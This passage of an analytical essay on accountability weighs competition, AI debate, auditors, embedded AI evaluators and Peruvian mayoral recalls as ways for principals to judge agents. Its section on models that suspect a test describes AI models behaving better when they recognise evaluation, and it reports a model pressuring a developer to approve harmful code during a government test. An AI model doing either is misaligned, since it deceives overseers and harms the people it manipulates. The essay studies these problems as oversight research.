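| Recommends the right drug | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Company A prefers the biased system. But if the doctor is using it, B and C would both gain by offering an honest system and winning the contract. Once the doctor has an honest system, no company can replace it with a biased one, because she would not switch.

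The general proof works the same way. Suppose the user is doing worse than she would with a system that shared her aims. Any company could offer such a system and win her over. If the market is in equilibrium, no company wants to, so every company must like the present outcome at least as much as the one in which she uses that system. The same ranking holds under any weighted average of the companies' preferences, and one such average nearly matches the user's own. Collina and colleagues show that she therefore loses at most 2ε compared with using a system that shared her aims.

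The result does not cover biases that all the companies share. If the doctor could also prescribe nothing, all three drug companies would still rather sell some drug than none, and their average aim would favour prescribing by 0.1. Even with the best constant, an error of 0.05 remains, so patients could be as much as 0.1 worse off than with the ideal system. Competition among drug companies can correct a preference for one drug over another, but it offers less protection against overtreatment. Competition among garages likewise offers less protection against unnecessarily large repairs if all the garages earn more from them.

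An even bigger limitation is that the user has to work out her expected benefit from each system, the ability Guerrero thinks voters lack. Suppose the doctor overrates the biased system by 0.15, perhaps because it explains its advice more persuasively. She then values it at 0.62, more than the honest system's 0.60, so B and C gain nothing by offering an honest system. The theorem shows what competition achieves for someone who can already evaluate agents. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the user draws correct conclusions and uses the systems as well as possible.

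The assumption is easier to satisfy in some settings than others. The doctor doesn't have to know why a recommendation is right if she can compare average recovery rates under each system. A hospital could make this comparison by assigning patients to the systems at random, but an individual patient could not, and a trial period would reveal little about advice whose effects take years to appear.

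Collina and colleagues also tested whether the condition on aims is realistic. In one experiment, they used 100 versions of a prompt to give an AI model slightly different tastes in films, then compared its ratings with average human ratings. The best weighted average of the versions had a squared error about 71 percent lower than the best single version, but a simple average did worse than that version. In a second experiment, they compared nine language models' answers to opinion surveys with real people's answers, and the best weighted combinations generally came closer than any one model. These experiments make the condition more plausible, but they don't test whether users can tell which system serves them best.

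### Letting AI systems argue

A user who can't work out which adviser is better might still be able to follow an argument between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, each trying to win. They hoped lying would be harder than refuting a lie. If so, the judge could reach conclusions he could not have reached alone.

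Early experiments gave mixed results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people short written arguments for competing answers to hard reading questions, and found that the arguments didn't help. A year later Julian Michael and colleagues tried longer debates, in which people who had read a story argued before judges who had not. The judges were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when they talked to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

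Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in 2024. Human judges who couldn't see the story answered 88 percent of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60 percent without help. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. This check probably matters a great deal, because it reduces the expertise a judge needs. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found the same year that debate was most useful to weaker AI judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked, and less reliably useful when the debaters were simply more capable.

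In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on disputed factual claims about COVID-19 rather than on stories. People judged the claims more accurately after two AI advisers debated them than after a discussion with one adviser. Also in 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how debate's success rate changes as the gap in ability between a system and its overseer grows. Using chess-style ratings, they estimated that debate would succeed only about 52 percent of the time against a system rated 400 points above its overseer.

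Together, the experiments are the best direct evidence that rivalry can help someone who can't judge the work itself. As in Babichenko's results, rivals help most when they make claims the judge can check. But the models in these studies were much weaker than those available in late 2026, and a judge who could follow their arguments might not be able to follow a debate between newer ones. How a novice should choose between two experts who disagree is also an old philosophical problem, which Alvin Goldman posed without reference to AI.

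### When rivals make the same mistakes

Rivals can't expose a mistake they all make. Suppose two AI advisers each answer 20 percent of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on only 4 percent of questions, and when one is wrong, the other disagrees 80 percent of the time. If half of each adviser's mistakes are shared, both are wrong on 10 percent of questions, and when one is wrong, the other disagrees only 50 percent of the time. The user may feel safer because the advisers now agree on 80 percent of questions instead of 68 percent, but when they agree, they are wrong about 13 percent of the time, up from 6 percent.

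Shared mistakes seem to be common. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random wrong answers to a four-option question would match only a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported a similar trend that year and also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves.

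Multiple-choice tests are a crude guide to how often two systems would give the same bad medical or financial advice. Still, the findings are a reason to doubt that consulting more AI advisers adds much independent judgment. They also matter for the theorem by Collina and colleagues, which requires the systems' biases to differ. Human advisers can share errors too, as when two doctors who trained at the same school wrongly recommend the same operation.

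Rivals may also know about each other's failings and keep quiet. Suppose two surgeons each earn 50 a year while neither criticises the other. One of them could expose the other's unnecessary operations, earn 100 this year by taking patients, and then earn 30 a year once the other retaliates. If d is the value today of a dollar earned next year, staying quiet pays when:

50/(1 − d) ≥ 100 + 30d/(1 − d)

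This holds when d is at least about 0.71, so two surgeons who expect to work in the same town for years would probably say nothing. A newcomer with no patients to lose or a surgeon about to retire has more reason to speak up.

This kind of silence is harder to maintain in elections, because only one side can win office and every vote one side gains is a loss to the other. The same is true of an AI debate with one winner. However, politicians want things besides votes. If the same donors pay both parties, each may attack the other's record on crime and taxes while neither mentions the favours both have done for the donors.

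## The reply that trusted intermediaries can judge for us

A newspaper that takes no money from those donors could report the favours that both parties keep quiet about, and its readers would learn about their officials' conduct without reading any contracts. An intermediary is a third party, such as a newspaper, an auditor or a rating body, that evaluates agents for principals who cannot. A patient with a good intermediary can use her right to leave without any medical knowledge of her own, because she can rely on somebody else's. But she first has to find out whom to trust, so Guerrero's doubt about endorsements applies here too.

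### When a listener can learn from a speaker

In *The Democratic Dilemma*, Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins (1998) worked out when people can learn from someone who knows more than they do. The listener has to believe that the speaker knows something useful and has a reason to be truthful about it. Shared interests can supply that reason, as when a neighbour who lives behind the same flood barrier warns that it is cracking. Outside forces can also supply it, if the speaker expects somebody to check the claim, faces a penalty for lying, or has to go to some expense to speak at all.

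Suppose a contractor offers an engineer $2,000 to report falsely that the barrier needs rebuilding, and the engineer would lose a licence worth $100,000 if anyone found out. Lying then pays only if the chance of discovery is below 2 percent. A resident who knows this can believe the engineer even if they share no aims. By contrast, if a shop owner gives up a day's sales to speak against the mayor, residents learn that the issue matters to her, but not that she is right.

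Lupia and McCubbins tested these conditions by asking people to predict coin tosses they couldn't see. A second participant, who may or may not have seen the coin, told them it was heads or tails. In some rounds this speaker earned money when the listener guessed correctly, and in others when the listener guessed wrongly. Some rounds had a penalty for lying. Listeners mostly followed the speaker's advice when the conditions held and mostly ignored it otherwise. The experimenters told listeners about the speaker's incentives, but a patient may not know that her doctor owns a share of the clinic he recommends, and someone who only seems trustworthy can mislead her.

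An earlier study, Lupia's *Shortcuts versus Encyclopedias* (1994), suggests that real voters can do something similar. It used an exit poll from Los Angeles County in 1988, when Californians voted on five complicated proposals to reform car insurance. Voters who knew little about the proposals but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like well-informed voters. They could learn from the industry even if they distrusted it, because they knew what it wanted. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because people who notice the industry's position may differ in other ways from people who don't.

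### Fire alarms

Intermediaries can also save a principal from having to watch all the time. McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for the US Congress to oversee government agencies. In police patrols, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work for problems. In a fire-alarm system, it gives citizens and interest groups ways to inspect decisions, object to them and seek a remedy, so legislators can concentrate on the decisions that somebody complains about. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had mostly chosen fire alarms, and that observers had mistaken this for neglect of oversight.

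Voters can rely on the same arrangement. If a city must publish its inspection reports on the flood barrier, a retired engineer who lives behind it may read them, and everyone else can wait to hear from her. The threat of removal then works even though hardly any voters follow what the mayor does, as long as the mayor expects somebody to raise the alarm.

Fire-alarm oversight depends on somebody noticing the harm and having enough at stake to speak up. A patient who feels well after an unnecessary operation sees no reason to complain. If a tariff costs each of 20 million households $5 a year and brings a manufacturer $50 million, the manufacturer will hire lobbyists, while few households will write a letter. Police-patrol oversight, such as auditing a sample of cases, works better here because it doesn't need a victim to complain. Alarms can also be false. An opposition party gains from calling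 every repair a scandal, so voters need some reason to believe an alarm, such as a penalty for false ones.

### How a novice can compare experts

Two alarms may contradict each other, as when one engineer calls the barrier unsafe and another says it is sound. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Goldman (2001) listed five kinds of evidence that could help a novice choose between them:

- the arguments that each expert gives and how each answers the other
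- how many other experts agree with each
- what other people qualified to judge expertise think of them, including through credentials
- their interests and biases
- their past records

The resident can't check the engineers' calculations, but she may notice that one engineer answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. Goldman counted this as indirect evidence of who knows more. It is risky evidence, since a quick debater can be a poor engineer. Agreement among engineers can mislead her too. If ten engineers support one side only because they repeat whatever a famous professor says, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the professor's opinion. To count them as separate support, she needs some reason to think they would have disagreed if the professor had been wrong.

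Records are useful because some claims become easier to check over time. In Goldman's example, a novice can't tell whether an astronomer has predicted an eclipse correctly until the day arrives, when anyone can see for themselves. An expert with a long list of such successes probably knows something that the novice doesn't. But the theorems about forecasters showed that a record is better evidence of expertise when the predictions were hard and the novice can compare them with a rival's.

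### Who evaluates the evaluator?

The obvious objection is that relying on intermediaries moves the problem instead of solving it. If a patient can't judge a surgeon, she may be no better at judging the board that rates surgeons. She could ask a professor of medicine about the board, but then she has to judge the professor, and so on without end.

The usual reply is that an intermediary can be easier to judge than the agent. A patient without medical training can't tell whether a surgeon should have operated, but can find out who pays the rating board, whether surgeons can remove its members, and whether it has ever given a powerful hospital a bad rating. The chain of evaluators can end once it reaches a question the principal can answer.

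Intermediaries can also help a principal who is poor at judging them. Suppose an honest auditor approves 90 percent of good agents and 10 percent of bad ones, a gap of 0.8 between the two rates, while a bought auditor approves every agent. If half of auditors are bought and the principal can't tell which, following a randomly chosen auditor still gives a gap of 0.4. If the principal's own judgment gives a gap of only 0.1, following the auditor is better as long as more than one auditor in eight is honest.

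That calculation assumes that good and bad agents are equally likely to have a bought auditor. If agents choose their own auditors, the bad ones have more reason to look for one who can be bought. Suppose every bad agent hires a bought auditor and every good agent hires an honest one. Bad agents then always win approval and good agents win it 90 percent of the time, so the gap is −0.1. Letting agents pick their auditors can therefore make following the audits worse than ignoring them, even when every good agent's auditor is honest.

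Checking a sample can keep auditors honest without repeating all their work. If an auditor falsifies 30 percent of readings, an inspector who rechecks ten at random has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one false reading. Someone still has to recheck the readings and punish dishonest auditors, but this is much less work than auditing every agent. Rechecking is impossible if the auditor reports only general impressions or if the agent can keep the underlying evidence secret.

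### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to have private auditors measure their pollution every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine airborne matter such as soot), while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Even if every factory the auditors reported was over the limit, a factory over the limit still had an 88 percent chance of passing, so the signal gap was at most about 0.12.

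The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. Half kept the old system. For the rest, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent technicians to repeat some of the readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly for the factories under the new one. Those factories responded by cutting pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with the biggest cuts among the worst polluters.

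This strongly supports the reply to the regress. The auditors had the expertise all along, and many became honest when their incentives changed. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeated readings mattered most. The principal was also unusually capable. Gujarat's regulator had staff who could measure pollution and the power to close a factory, while an ordinary voter has neither.

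### Audits and elections in Brazil

Voters in Brazil used the results of government audits. In 2003, the federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing their use of federal money. Auditors published their findings and sent them to the media. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2008) studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could run again in 2004. Auditors had reported on 205 before the election and on 168 only afterwards. Because the lottery decided the timing, Ferraz and Finan could compare mayors whose voters had seen the report with equally corrupt mayors whose voters had not.

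For a mayor with two reported violations, which was about average, publishing the audit before the election lowered the chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, or about a sixth. Where a local radio station could spread the news, that chance fell by 11 points. Mayors with clean audits did better where there was local radio, so the audits helped voters keep good officials as well as remove bad ones. Voters could use the findings without knowing how to read a municipal budget, but they needed the auditor and usually a broadcaster.

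The lottery answers much of the regress objection, because mayors couldn't choose their auditors and auditors couldn't single out the government's enemies. But the audits may have worked mostly through the threat of legal punishment rather than through the vote. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), by Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan, found that corruption was 8 percent lower in municipalities that had been audited before. They attributed most of this reduction to politicians' fear of legal punishment and a smaller part to fear of losing elections, so an intermediary whose findings can lead to prosecution may not need voters very much.

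### When voters ignore a borrowed evaluation

Trials elsewhere have been much less encouraging. Thad Dunning and colleagues (2019), in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, combined the results of the Metaketa I project. Independent teams planned seven randomised trials in six countries and agreed in advance how to analyse them together. The Indian trial was not completed, leaving two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. Shortly before an election, the teams gave voters information about their politicians' performance, through leaflets, videos and similar means. On average, the information didn't noticeably raise support for the incumbent among voters who had expected worse, or lower it among those who had expected better.

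Single studies are more likely to be published if their results are striking, so a null result from six coordinated trials deserves considerable weight. It doesn't contradict the Brazilian audits, however, because the information reached voters differently. A radio station tells a whole town at once, and the opposition then repeats the story for weeks. A voter who receives a leaflet at her door may not know whether her neighbours received one, may not trust the sender, and can easily forget it by election day.

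The Brazilian trial in the project suggests another explanation. In *Norms versus Action*, Taylor Boas, Daniel Hidalgo and Marcus Melo (2019) told voters in the state of Pernambuco whether its accounts court had approved or rejected their mayor's accounts. The news had no clear effect on their votes. Yet when a survey described an imaginary mayor with rejected accounts, voters said they would be much less likely to support him. So they understood the information and disapproved of the conduct, but other things mattered more to them when they judged a real mayor, and a reliable intermediary can't change that.

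In a related study, *Competence versus Priorities*, Boas, Hidalgo and Guillermo Toral (2021) found that signs of good schools lowered Brazilian voters' support for their mayor, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They found this both in a field experiment that gave voters accurate information about their municipality's school results and in a comparison of municipalities that had narrowly met or missed an official target for school quality. Parents with children in municipal schools, however, rewarded good results. A further survey experiment suggested that support fell because voters who cared less about education took good schools as a sign that the mayor was neglecting other services.

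Those voters may have been wrong about the mayor's budget, but they didn't necessarily misuse the information. A rating of schools helps voters who want better schools, but a voter who mainly wants a clinic needs a different rating. An intermediary therefore has to know what its audience values as well as how well the agent performed. This is easier for a pollution auditor, who measures against a legal limit, than for anyone who rates a mayor.

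### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Users of AI systems face an extreme version of the problem because the company that makes a system holds much of the evidence about it. A user can switch from one system to another but can't inspect how either company trains its models or what went wrong in its tests. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's own controls.

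In October 2026, six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, began working inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore wants evaluators to examine the material and share their evidence and conclusions.

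OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in November by making agreements with four groups, which it lists in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models covertly undermine their developers' control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms of all four agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

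| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator examines | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models, with access like an employee's | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert their developers' control | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
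| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run, and the monitoring of models | Independent publication, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good the company's own behavioural tests are | Independent publication, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

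Apollo's staff also can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo's staff may disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that these agreements give them less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, which was access like that of an employee.

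By the standards of Lupia and McCubbins, such evaluators do well on knowledge, but their incentives are less certain. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, and that each chooses who reviews it. The companies feared losing trade secrets, and one measure under discussion would bar evaluators from working inside two companies at once. That would protect secrets, but it would also make it harder for one team to produce the comparison between companies that a user needs when deciding whether to switch.

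Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with the stricter rules for accountants and adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. On this account, Anthropic can replace its evaluator, but the public, for whom the evaluator is supposed to judge, cannot.

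Another difficulty is who pays the evaluator. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). The Gujarat experiment supports that view. Anthropic also acknowledges, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

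More evaluators are likely to follow. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, AI companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. But as Anthropic notes in announcing its partnership with Accenture, there is no settled system for funding such work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the findings.

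### What METR has found so far

An evaluator's willingness to disagree with the company is one of the few things an outsider can check. METR has a reasonable record of this. METR (2026) concluded in May that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. An evaluator that only wanted to please the company would probably have left that out.

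The most informative verdict for a user came in October, from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of its safeguards and training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would have detected a higher risk.

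The signal gap may be small, because a finding of low risk would be likely if the models were safe but might also be fairly likely if they were not. Jurkovic and colleagues took on the review before Anthropic announced METR's embedded access, and they relied only on an internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the review but did neither. Examples that appeared in the internal version but not the public one led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had seemed.

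Waiting to see whether METR's judgments prove right won't help much either, because a record of predicting no catastrophe is weak evidence until one happens. Suppose one evaluator correctly puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent a year, and another gives the same figure when the true chance is 1 percent. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is 99 percent in the first case and 90 percent in the second. Goldman's astronomer could build a useful record because eclipses are frequent and predictable.

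Cotra (2026), who works at METR, offers a better way to judge evaluators in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and methods as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views. The scientists would still have to trust that METR is not lying, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgment. The public could then rely on critics with no connection to METR or the company being evaluated, which would make it much harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

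METR's largest study so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how hard this is in practice. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could disclose this and describe in general terms what was missing. A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that METR's main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. White refused to give the committee the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Even members of Parliament therefore have to judge the finding by what they think of METR.

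### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a building, an AI model may recognise when it is being tested and behave better. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour, and it gives this as another reason not to rely on tests of finished models.

Suppose a safe model passes a test 90 percent of the time and an unsafe one passes 10 percent of the time, a gap of 80 percentage points. If the unsafe model recognised 90 percent of tests and behaved like the safe one in those, the gap would shrink to 8 points. The effect would be smaller if the model only sometimes changed its behaviour when it suspected a test, but an evaluator who doesn't know how often that happens will find a good result hard to interpret.

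Evaluators already disagree about why some models behave better in tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to pressure a real software developer into approving harmful code during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree over whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of being tested. The test results would be the same under either explanation, so repeating the tests wouldn't settle the question. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

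Models may behave well only because they suspect a test. Embedded evaluators can partly address this problem because they can examine models' ordinary work as well as their test results. Apollo's investigation at OpenAI, for example, covers whether models have tried to subvert control during internal use. A model might suspect a test there too, but it would have to behave well nearly all the time to avoid leaving evidence. If suspicion were its only reason for behaving well, users would be safe for as long as the suspicion lasted.

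### Public leaderboards

Most people who choose an AI system will never read an evaluator's report. A leaderboard is simpler because it ranks systems by their scores. On Chatbot Arena, one of the best known, visitors see two answers to their question and vote for the one they prefer, and the votes are turned into a ranking. The answers are anonymous, so visitors can't easily favour a particular company.

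Companies can still influence the ranking in other ways. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. It counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before the release of Llama 4. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from visitors' comparisons, while 83 models with openly available weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) together received about 30 percent. A company can use that data to train models that do well on the leaderboard. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

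Private testing lets a company benefit from luck. Suppose it submits 27 equally good versions, and luck moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best score will, on average, be about 20 points above the version's true level. A rival that submits only one version can't expect this advantage, so it may rank lower even if its model is slightly better. More votes would reduce the role of luck, but a company could still choose the version that best suited the leaderboard's visitors, even if it was worse for other users.

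Singh and colleagues proposed that leaderboards limit private versions and forbid companies from withdrawing scores. A user could check whether a leaderboard has such rules without knowing anything about AI. She would find it harder to check whether visitors voted for the right answers, since many of them couldn't judge the answers either and may have preferred the more pleasing one. Fixed tests with known answers don't rely on votes, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught a model to game them, as Cotra notes of companies' published safety tests.

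## Do people remove officials for poor performance?

Researchers can test the disagreement between Guerrero and the defenders of ordinary voters. If voters can neither monitor nor judge officials, they should remove good mayors about as often as bad ones, and the signal gap should be close to zero. If rough outcomes are enough for voters to judge officials by, the gap should be positive, at least for services that people can see. Przeworski and Bagg could accept either result, because their case for elections doesn't depend on voters removing the right people.

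Peru is a good test case because it has used recalls more than any other country. Voters in a Peruvian recall decide only whether an official should go, so they don't have to compare candidates. Most recalls take place in municipalities with fewer than 5,000 voters, where many residents can see for themselves what the mayor does. If voters there can't tell good officials from bad ones, people judging a national legislator are unlikely to do better.

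### How recalls work in Peru

Peru introduced recalls of local officials in 1993. *Accountability, Political Capture, and Selection into Politics* (Artiles, Kleine-Rueschkamp and León-Ciliotta, 2021) describes the procedure. An organiser buys a kit of official forms, names the officials to be recalled and gives a reason, without having to prove it. If 25 percent of the municipality's voters sign, a vote follows. An official loses office if turnout is at least 50 percent and a majority of the valid votes favour removal.

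Between 1997 and 2013, people bought more than 20,000 kits, and more than 5,000 officials faced a recall vote in 747 municipalities, 45 percent of the country's total. Most were councillors, but 1,113 of the votes concerned mayors. In the term that began after the 2010 elections, about a fifth of mayors faced a recall vote, and a quarter of those lost.

### Who starts a recall

Alisha Holland and José Incio argue in *Imperfect Recall* (2019) that politicians organise recalls to pursue vendettas. According to Artiles and colleagues, they found that former rivals of the mayor filed 18 percent of requests. The most common reasons given were claims that nobody could verify, such as incompetence or broken promises. Organisers filed more than half of the petitions as soon as the law allowed, which left little time to see how the mayor would perform. A University of Pittsburgh summary of the paper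 reports that recalls were also more common after close elections and where the mayor was a woman.

The figure of 18 percent probably understates how many organisers were politicians. Haman (2021), in *Recall Elections*, found that 74 percent of the organisers across all 1,113 votes on mayors had run in some election or belonged to a party. They were not necessarily all seeking revenge, since the people in a village who know how to run a petition are likely to have been in politics before.

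Losing candidates had a motive to seek a recall, because if the mayor and at least a third of the council lost, the municipality held new elections that a former loser could win. Finding enough signatures was not very hard, since the average mayor elected in 2014 had won only 35 percent of the vote.

In 2015 Peru abolished these new elections and limited recalls to the third year of a mayor's term. The share of municipalities holding a recall then fell from 24 percent to 1.6 percent, which suggests that many organisers had wanted the office more than better government. But that year Peru also banned mayors from running for immediate re-election, so rivals had less reason to damage them.

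A recall can still be useful when its organisers are self-interested. In the fire-alarm system that McCubbins and Schwartz described, the people who raise the alarm usually have something to gain. Even if organisers target good and bad mayors equally often, voters can keep the good ones and remove the bad ones.

### Does the vote separate good mayors from bad ones?

Holland and Incio found that Peruvian mayors who performed better were more likely to survive a recall vote. They measured performance by the share of its budget that a municipality managed to spend. This measure is reasonable because Peruvian municipalities often leave much of their money unspent when they can't get projects approved, so an unspent budget may mean an unbuilt road. It is still crude, because a mayor can also spend the whole budget on an unnecessary stadium.

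Haman used the same measure for mayors elected in 2010 and found no such pattern. Neither spending the budget in the first year in office nor investing more than in the previous two years predicted which mayors faced a vote or which lost one. The last column of the table follows from Haman's other figures.

| Mayors by share of budget spent | Faced a recall vote | Lost office | Lost office, among those who faced a vote |
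|---|---|---|---|
| Best 5% | 26.3% | 7.5% | 29% |
| Best 30% | 24.9% | 6.7% | 27% |
| Worst 30% | 20.5% | 5.8% | 28% |
| Worst 5% | 21.3% | 3.8% | 18% |

If the best 30 percent of mayors count as good and the worst 30 percent as bad, the signal gap among those who faced a vote is only about 0.01. The top and bottom rows look worse for voters, but each covers only about 80 mayors. Six lost office in one group and three in the other.

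Haman's result is weaker evidence against voters than it first appears, because the analysis of removals covers only 376 votes, too few for a precise estimate. For a mayor who spends 30 percentage points more of the budget than another, the results are compatible with odds of removal anywhere from more than 40 percent lower to about 60 percent higher. The data therefore don't rule out the effect that Holland and Incio found.

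The odds of removal were about 80 percent higher if the recall's organiser had previously run for office, and lower if the mayor had won a larger share of the vote. Haman concludes that recalls are mainly a way for individuals to gain power. The evidence on organisers fits this conclusion well, but the evidence on voters supports it less clearly.

### Rubbish, schools and recalls

Residents notice services more than budgets. *Electoral Accountability and Fiscal Federalism* (Porras-Mendoza, Hankla and Martinez-Vazquez, 2021) examines waste collection and primary education in 1,632 Peruvian municipalities. Waste collection is a local responsibility. In primary education, municipalities mostly help with buildings and equipment, while other levels of government do the rest.

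One study of mayoral recalls ranked outcomes from no recall vote, to surviving one, to removal. Mayors had about 28 percent lower odds of a worse outcome in places with daily waste collection. Each additional percentage point in the primary school dropout rate raised those odds by about 4 percent. At the next ordinary election, daily waste collection improved a mayor's chances, but the dropout rate made no clear difference. Voters therefore seem to have responded more consistently to waste collection, which was easier to see and to blame on the mayor.

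Porras-Mendoza and colleagues conclude that Peruvians use their votes rationally to reward and punish local officials, but the recall results don't quite establish this. The waste collection figures come from 2010, the year before these mayors took office, so voters may have been rewarding them for services they inherited. The analysis also controls for a municipality's land area but not its number of voters. Larger towns are more likely to need daily collection, and Haman found that they have fewer recalls, perhaps because a quarter of the voters is more people to reach. Some of the apparent reward for waste collection may therefore be due to town size.

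Even taken at face value, the effects are small. About 5.5 percent of the mayors lost a recall. If the odds were 28 percent lower with daily collection, about 4.3 percent of the mayors who had it would have lost a recall, compared with 5.9 percent of the others, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. Ordinary elections seem to have mattered more. Just under a third of the mayors who ran again won, and daily collection raised their chances by about six percentage points.

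Voters show a similar preference for visible spending. Mayors who invested more per person in projects such as buildings and roads had a lower risk of recall, while those with higher running costs had a higher risk. Voters may have been right to suspect waste in the running costs, but they may also have preferred new facilities, such as clinics, to staff for existing ones.

### Who runs after a removal?

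In the model of the signal gap, replacements come from the same pool as the agents they replace. Recalls in Peru seem to have made the pool worse. Artiles and colleagues compared municipalities where the mayor narrowly lost a recall with those where the mayor narrowly survived. A town where 51 percent voted for removal should be much like one where 49 percent did, except that it lost its mayor. If different kinds of people then run in the next regular election, the removal is probably the reason.

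Candidates who ran after a removal had about half a year less schooling. They were 8.5 percentage points less likely to have attended university, a drop of 22 percent from an average of 39 percent. They also had less experience as mayors and were less likely to have worked in the public sector. The number of candidates didn't change, so less qualified candidates apparently replaced better qualified ones.

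Artiles and colleagues think that good candidates stayed away because they had learned that even a mayor who performed well could be removed for political reasons. The drop in candidates' education was much larger when a politician who had run in the previous election organised the recall, but it didn't depend on how much of the budget the removed mayor had spent. Candidates were also less educated in municipalities that had held no recall but were near one that had removed its mayor. People with good careers elsewhere had the most to lose from a job that might end early, and the candidates who ran after a removal could expect to earn about 11 percent less in the private sector.

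Voters seem to have made up for most of this by choosing the better candidates from a weaker pool. The winners had only about 0.16 years less schooling than winners elsewhere and were only 3 percentage points less likely to have attended university. But there are far fewer winners than candidates, so these estimates are imprecise, and the winners' education could have fallen as much as the candidates' did.

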